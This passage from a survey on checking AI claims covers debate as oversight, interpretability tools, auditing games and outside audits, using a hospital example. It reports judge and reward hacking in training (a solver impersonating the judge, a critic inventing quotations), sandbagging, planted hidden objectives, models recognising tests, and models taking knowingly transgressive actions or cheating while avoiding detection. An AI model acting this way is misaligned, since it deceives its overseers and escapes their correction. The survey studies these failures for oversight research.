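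*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of about 100 words each. The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

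The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would probably have raised their score too. The percentages fit a group of about 90 judges, for whom a 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%. The debates clearly changed judges' answers, but the evidence that they ended up better than chance is weaker. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so comparing the two groups' changes favors debate. Their final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

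Judges were right more often when they were confident, however. In pooled results from two of Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A hospital could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, but at that accuracy about one in four of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

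In practice, a judge often knows the model's answer before starting to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four hard questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

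Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which is roughly a debate with one turn each. This made them less inclined to follow the chatbot. In an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned, they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, though. Scepticism lowers accuracy when the chatbot is right. If scepticism raised accuracy by 15 points on the quarter of questions that the chatbot got wrong and lowered it by 5 points on the rest, the two effects would cancel. A hospital might still want the more sceptical judges, because wrongly accepting dangerous advice is usually worse than wrongly rejecting good advice.

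In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges often sided with a debater whose case contained a cognitive bias, though the few who based their decision on inconsistencies did so less often.

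### Models as judges

A hospital might use a trusted AI model as the judge to save physicians' time. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models weaker than the debaters and recorded each model's accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
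| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges probably knew many of the answers already, which left debate less room to help. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from fairly good accuracy to about the level of random guessing.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. After debates, these judges' accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to a false belief may be following its instructions.

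Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their version of debate, a proposer answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its answer. A critic then says whether it agrees, and why. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

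Each judge's score is a macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse. The judges in the successful pairings also usually worked through the problem themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one of the failed pairings, the judge had worked through the problem in 82% of those from consultancies but only 31% of those from debates. When a critic was present, this judge tended to summarise the disagreement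 instead of checking who was right.

The benefit came mainly from catching errors. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. On the programming problems, judges given a second consultant instead of a critic did worse than those given a critic, so extra advice alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement, without the rebuttals, did as well as those who saw the full exchange.

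The critic's advantage is hard to separate from the models' general ability, because there were only five pairings and the successful ones were also the most capable. But the proposed condition is easy to check before relying on a critic. The hospital could test whether the critic spots dangerous advice more reliably than the judge does alone, using conversations that its physicians have already scored.

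### Letting the experts settle the dispute

A judge who can't follow the arguments might do better if the AI consultants first tried to agree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two consultants look for the point that causes their disagreement. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after debate.

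Other comparisons make the method look less impressive. Since exactly one consultant was right each time, a coin flip would have scored 50%, about the same as debate. Showing the judge both consultants' arguments, with no interaction between the two, scored 57.0%. Always believing the consultant with the better record would have scored 64.6%, more than the new method.

The judge also contributed very little. The consultants ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When both consultants settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, a judge that almost always accepts agreed answers can't catch the error. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the arguments.

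Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. That assumption may be reasonable when two honest models make different mistakes on an exam. A hospital checking a company's claims would be unwise to rely on it, because the company's model could persuade the other model to accept a falsehood, or both models could have the same hidden aim.

### Training debaters to win

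In all these experiments, the AI debaters were told to argue but were not trained to win. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models, and training makes the judge's weaknesses more dangerous. If the judge prefers long arguments, debaters that write them win more often, and training strengthens the habit. Learning to exploit a judge's systematic errors in this way is called judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

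Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can limit the problem. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and didn't have the correct answers.

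Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. For example, it learned to write comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this or something similar. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a fraction $r$ of the votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of $r$ and the critic $1 - r$. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

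$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Two percentage points is a small gain, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This is useful for questions without known answers, where developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic also soon learned to win almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

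Results were worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, though the solver also became more aggressive. So rebuttals may be useful in training with a weak judge, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues used untrained debaters.

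Training also overrode the players' instructions. The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected one, so it learned to criticise almost everything. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. That is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, since they didn't start with a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training.

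Some of the judge's vulnerability may come from the gap in ability between it and the model it judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) suggests that the judge's own skill matters too. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems against different AI judges, without a critic. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to fool. But one of the better judges accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. With only 12 pairings of model and judge, the study couldn't statistically separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap, and nobody yet knows whether its results apply to much larger models.

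### Whether a jury is harder to fool

One proposed remedy is to use several judges, since an argument that misleads one may not mislead the others. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 65% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

Voting looked promising for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

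When the judges were models, no voting or discussion method significantly improved the group's accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised the share of correct judgments from 58.3% to 64.3%.

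*SLMJury* (2026) also found that model judges make similar mistakes. The best jury of three was right about whether answers were correct 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. Three equally accurate judges whose mistakes were unrelated would have reached about 97%. A hospital would therefore gain little from adding judges unless they made different mistakes.

Carro and colleagues' debaters had no training against these judges, so the experiments measured how juries handle ordinary mistakes. A debater trained against a jury could learn arguments that fool most of its members. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. However, the experiments with trained debaters described above all used a single judge model.

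### What the debaters argued about

All of these experiments tested debate on questions such as whether a claim about COVID-19 is true or whether a program works. None had debaters argue about the properties of another model, such as how often it gives dangerous advice or whether it has a hidden aim.

The debaters usually had some way of finding the truth. They had read the story, could cite sources or could work through the problem. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped only when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Two debaters arguing about B's hidden aims might know no more than the judge, who would then have to choose between two guesses.

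The experiments are more relevant to rate claims, which depend on judgments of individual replies. For each reply, a critic could point out a drug interaction that B overlooked, and a physician or a trusted model could decide whether the objection was right.

However, a judge's errors could easily distort such a rate. Suppose B's advice is dangerous in 2% of conversations, and a judge assisted by a critic catches 90% of the dangerous replies but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The judge would report a rate of

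$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%,$$

more than three times the true rate. Judging more conversations would only make the hospital more certain of the wrong number. The hospital could correct for the errors if it knew how often the judge made each kind, but to find that out, its physicians would have to score a sample of the conversations themselves.

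## How well does interpretability reveal what a model hides?

The hospital still can't verify the company's claim that assistant B has no hidden aim of promoting the company's products. Physicians who score B's replies see only what B writes, and two debaters may know no more about B's aims than the judge does. Interpretability researchers instead look for evidence in B's activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer (one of the successive stages of the computation) produces for every word B reads or writes. Nobody can recognise an aim by looking at these numbers, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

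### From activations to evidence

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To build one for deception, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. They recorded the activations and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. A linear probe turns an activation $a$ into a score

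$$w \cdot a + b,$$

where training chooses the numbers $w$ and $b$ so that dishonest cases score high and honest ones low.

If the score rises whenever B recommends the company's painkiller, the researcher has some evidence that B is deceiving patients. But the probe was trained on models that were playing a part, so it may be detecting acting or a salesman's tone rather than deception. The researcher would have to test it on conversations where somebody already knows whether the model is being deceptive. B may also not use the information that the probe detects in its activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

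A sparse autoencoder doesn't require examples of deception. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature. Most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one activation. People or other models label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Suppose a feature labelled "advertising" is active while B answers a question about headaches. The researcher should investigate, but the label may be wrong, and even a correctly labelled feature may have no effect on B's advice.

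A steering vector can reveal an effect because the researcher uses it to change the model's activations. To make one, the researcher takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and calculates the difference in activations. Adding this difference to B's activations while B writes should make B more honest. If B then stops recommending the painkiller, the change has influenced the recommendation. However, the steered model is not quite the model that patients talk to, so what its answers reveal may not be true of B.

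An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt containing placeholder symbols and an ordinary question, such as whether a review is positive. At each placeholder they added an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

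$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. They then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

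It is hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, a problem it calls a text-inversion confound. If an oracle reports that B wants to sell painkillers, it may only have guessed this from the conversation, as any reader could.

### Games with a known answer

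Researchers can test whether such evidence leads to true conclusions by using models whose hidden behavior is already known. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behavior in a model and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking and had been trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. People can therefore sometimes uncover a hidden objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. The same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

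Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start fresh each time. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. One version flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the model not to confess, one more effective than the other. This produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

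The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. It made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
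|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. A second model, the helper, writes many varied prompts for the technique in use and returns all the results. A hospital that reaches B only through the company's chat window might not be able to use these techniques.

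White-box tools helped on some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, had an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

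Sometimes a white-box tool made a large difference. One model had been given a planted scepticism about laws regulating AI. On the easiest version of this model, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder surfaced features for AI governance and criticism of government. Prefilling with a helper did slightly better than the oracle, though, at 15. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling with a helper usually revealed that behavior, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

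If a similar investigation of B finds nothing, the hospital shouldn't be very reassured. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that B has a hidden aim, and that the investigation would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The chance that B has a hidden aim after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%.$$

At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, it would still be about 8%. The assumption about false alarms is also generous. All 56 models had a hidden behavior and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the experiment didn't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behavior in a model that had none.

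### Why good evidence may not help

Several tools gave the investigator relevant evidence without helping it succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of its attempts with text completion and no helper, it never tried the technique. A tool could also take time away from a better approach. After reading the records of automated test conversations, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these attempts, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the records, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone. The records helped it find some behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, but it missed others that it would normally have found.

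Honesty steering did the most damage because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions. If the hospital steered B towards honesty and B confessed to promoting painkillers, the hospital would need other evidence before believing the confession.

Even accurate evidence may not lead an investigator to the right explanation. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder provided a good clue by finding features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model cheated this way. The right explanation may be easy to check once somebody suggests it, but there are very many possible explanations.

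Some of these failures may be specific to Haiku 4.5, a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of helper and instructions may matter less as investigators become more capable. A better investigator would probably use its tools more often but would still need a way to tell false confessions from true ones.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied a different hidden behavior, called sandbagging. A sandbagging model conceals how capable it is, for example by failing a test it could pass. This could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

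A team of three or four people examined five models without knowing which ones were sandbagging. Two of them were. The team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't, so it classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

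The probes had correctly singled out Cedar, one of the sandbagging models. Its deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The team noticed this pattern but didn't rely on it because they couldn't establish that the probes were measuring deception.

The team had good reasons for doubt. The probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as using double negatives and repeating the options in a multiple-choice question. One innocent model looked suspicious because the team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. For the other sandbagging model, Oak, the probe scores made no sense. The team tested this probe by telling Oak to underperform. The scores didn't rise as they should have, so the team rightly ignored them.

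After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders. They found some potentially suspicious features, but they already knew which models were hiding something. They say it is unclear whether the team could have used these features during the game without wrongly flagging other models.

Training the models worked better than reading their activations. In a further 80 hours, the team was allowed to train each model on one correct solution to a test question and see how much its scores improved. This exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try the method on the tasks where Oak was sandbagging, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training also improved models that weren't sandbagging, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions.

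Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on correct solutions to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not anyone can detect it. This is a sensible precaution for capability tests, but it wouldn't settle the hospital's question, since a model can answer every test question correctly and still favor the company's painkillers. The game also involved only one team and a few models, so we can't infer from it how often these methods fail in general.

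### Planted secrets and natural ones

Researchers planted the behaviors in all these games, whereas a real hidden aim would more likely develop by accident during training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that natural problems may be harder to find, because planting a behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues note that the opposite is also possible, because a team trying to fool the detectors may produce models that are harder to catch than those that arise by accident.

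Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behavior that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising replies to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B read code in which a function took two numbers called "max" and "min", it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. It made the mistake in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused the error.

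They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. In some trials Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and for both models whose behavior they predicted. Adam Karvonen also led the development of activation oracles, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

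The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior itself, but they rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. When a secret has been planted, a researcher can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In natural cases, the cause is usually already in the conversation, along with many things that had no effect.

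This is good evidence against relying on the tools to explain ordinary behavior, but a hidden aim could resemble either kind of case. If B's activations represent the company's painkillers while a patient describes a skin rash, the concept will stand out much as a secret word does. If B favors the painkillers only when a patient mentions money, the researcher will again have to work out which part of the conversation mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also let the tools only read activations. They excluded steering, which changes activations, because it would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Their test therefore provides little evidence about how useful steering is for finding causes.

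### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use these methods on real products. Anthropic tried activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, among other methods, when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic describing one of its behavioral results as "confounded" by evidence that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more common. That suggests the ordinary tests had slightly underestimated how often the model would misbehave in real use, which Anthropic couldn't have learned from the transcripts alone. But suppressing a representation may affect a model in other ways, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

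The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

Internal evidence also changed how Anthropic interpreted some of Claude Mythos 5's behavior. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic's system card reports interpretability analyses indicating that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Without that evidence, a developer could have treated them as mistakes by a model that didn't realise it was overstepping. If the analyses are right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden probably wouldn't be enough to stop it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when an earlier model,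 Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the paper's interpretability tool revealed internal thoughts about how to avoid detection.

Researchers cannot directly confirm an interpretability tool's reading of what a model hides. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use interpretability in system cards for questions with no available ground truth, and usually hedge about how far to trust the results. Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help researchers come up with explanations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says natural-language autoencoders helped it find the training data responsible. Karvonen and colleagues examined this and the other published examples and found that Opus could guess the explanation each time from a description of the behavior alone. The tool might still make a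 correct guess more credible, but a developer could have reached the same guess with much less work.

### Using the mechanism to prove performance

If researchers understood how a model worked, they might be able to prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for very small language models that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 such models, which were right about 99.92% of the time on average. For each model, they wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. This is a rate claim, and a proof would establish it with no sampling error.

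The obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The number of possible inputs also grows very quickly with input length.

Gross and colleagues found a shorter proof by working out what the models do. Each model gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore calculate the attention and copying steps separately, then check only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It covers the remaining inputs by reasoning from these simpler ones, with worst-case assumptions about the order.

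| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation to save work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. All three proofs describe the same models, so the models' actual accuracy is the same in each case. The guarantees are lower because the proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The attention step, for instance, contains small irregularities that look like noise. They mostly do no harm in practice, but a proof must allow for them all pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

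This gets much worse in larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and $\delta_l$ is the new error that it adds. If each of 30 layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for the first error growing about a billionfold. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and even there the method gave no useful guarantee for the whole model.

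Other work proves weaker claims about more realistic models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers full pretrained language models, but guarantees only that a particular mechanism keeps working under small changes around one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explores building models so that such claims are easier to check, and explicitly doesn't aim to verify whole language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs still work only on small models.

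Estimating a model's behavior may be easier than proving claims about it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, gives a method for estimating a network's average output from its structure, without running it on any inputs. For wide networks of a simple kind, this was substantially more efficient than random sampling. So far the method applies to untrained networks with random weights. If it could be extended to trained language models, it might help with failures too rare for random tests to find.

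A proof about B would also need a mathematical definition of dangerous advice, which nobody has. Better tools also can't reveal everything a model hides. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give some models hidden behavior that no feasible inspection will detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

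## What does an outside audit add?

The teams in these auditing games could inspect the models' internals, but the hospital can't inspect assistant B's. It could instead rely on an auditor, an outside party to whom the company shows more than it shows its customers.

An auditor can use any of the methods described so far. It might have physicians score B's replies, use a rival model to criticise them or train a probe on B's activations. But somebody also has to decide who examines B, what they may see, who pays them and what they may publish, and bad decisions can undermine excellent technical work.

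Some relevant facts aren't in the model. Suppose the company had five groups of physicians score B's conversations and published only the most favorable result. B's weights and replies wouldn't show this, but an auditor who could read the company's records and interview its staff might find out.

### How much the auditor may see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to development records such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

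One of their reasons is that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. B may consist of a model and a filter that blocks dangerous replies. If B passes a black-box test, the model may be safe, or it may often write dangerous advice that the filter blocks. An auditor who can switch off the filter can tell which by testing the model alone.

White-box access also makes it easier to search for rare failures. Suppose the auditor wants to find a conversation in which B recommends a lethal dose. With black-box access, it has to try different wordings and check B's replies. If it has the weights, it can calculate gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a lethal recommendation. It can then keep adjusting the wording to raise that probability.

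Development records can help an auditor decide where to look. If the training data included thousands of conversations written by the company's sales department, the auditor would know to test B's product recommendations. Records of internal tests can also show whether the company trained B on the test questions, in which case B may not answer other questions as well.

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main argument is that evidence from a model's outputs is clearly about the model itself. If B recommends a lethal dose, nobody can dispute that it did so, but people can argue at length about what a high score on a deception probe means. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the company retrains the model. Cen and Alur accept that such tests have blind spots, such as what the developers intended and whether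 they followed good practice.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both treat black-box access as necessary but not always enough, and they differ mainly on how much more access to ask for. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

The right amount of access depends on the claim. To check B's rate of dangerous advice, an auditor needs little more than a random sample of real conversations and some physicians. To check for a hidden aim, it should have as much access as it can get. Even then, the auditing games suggest that Casper and colleagues may be too optimistic about white-box tools, since the most successful tools there were black-box. (Several of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models and would benefit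 from deeper access.)

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers while preventing them from copying the weights. Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests, since it could then train the next model to pass them.

### Four levels of assurance

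An audit can reach a correct conclusion about the wrong thing. The auditor might examine the version of B on the company's website while the hospital uses one that can also write prescriptions. Or the auditor might find that B is safe while the company neglects a riskier model that only its employees use. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of a company's activities as if it represented the whole.

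Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how far to trust an audit. Each level gives auditors all the access of the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What it could conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, through an interface for sending queries, plus a few internal documents | Its tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Deliberate concealment, or abilities that take skill to bring out |
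| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, training logs, safety documents and staff interviews, over months | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Every model, with white-box access, and every relevant decision, over years | The company has done no large training run in secret | Tampering with the monitoring system, or collusion among several parties |
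| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with evidence from the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs \$300,000 to \$600,000, an AAL-2 audit \$1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A hospital is unlikely to pay that much to check a chatbot, but all the company's customers could rely on the same audit.

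When Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of how the company used all its computing power, preferably with cryptographic proof of which training runs it carried out. AAL-4 also requires logs that nobody can secretly alter and chips that can prove what they have been running. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 with heavy investment in the technology, but they were very unsure.

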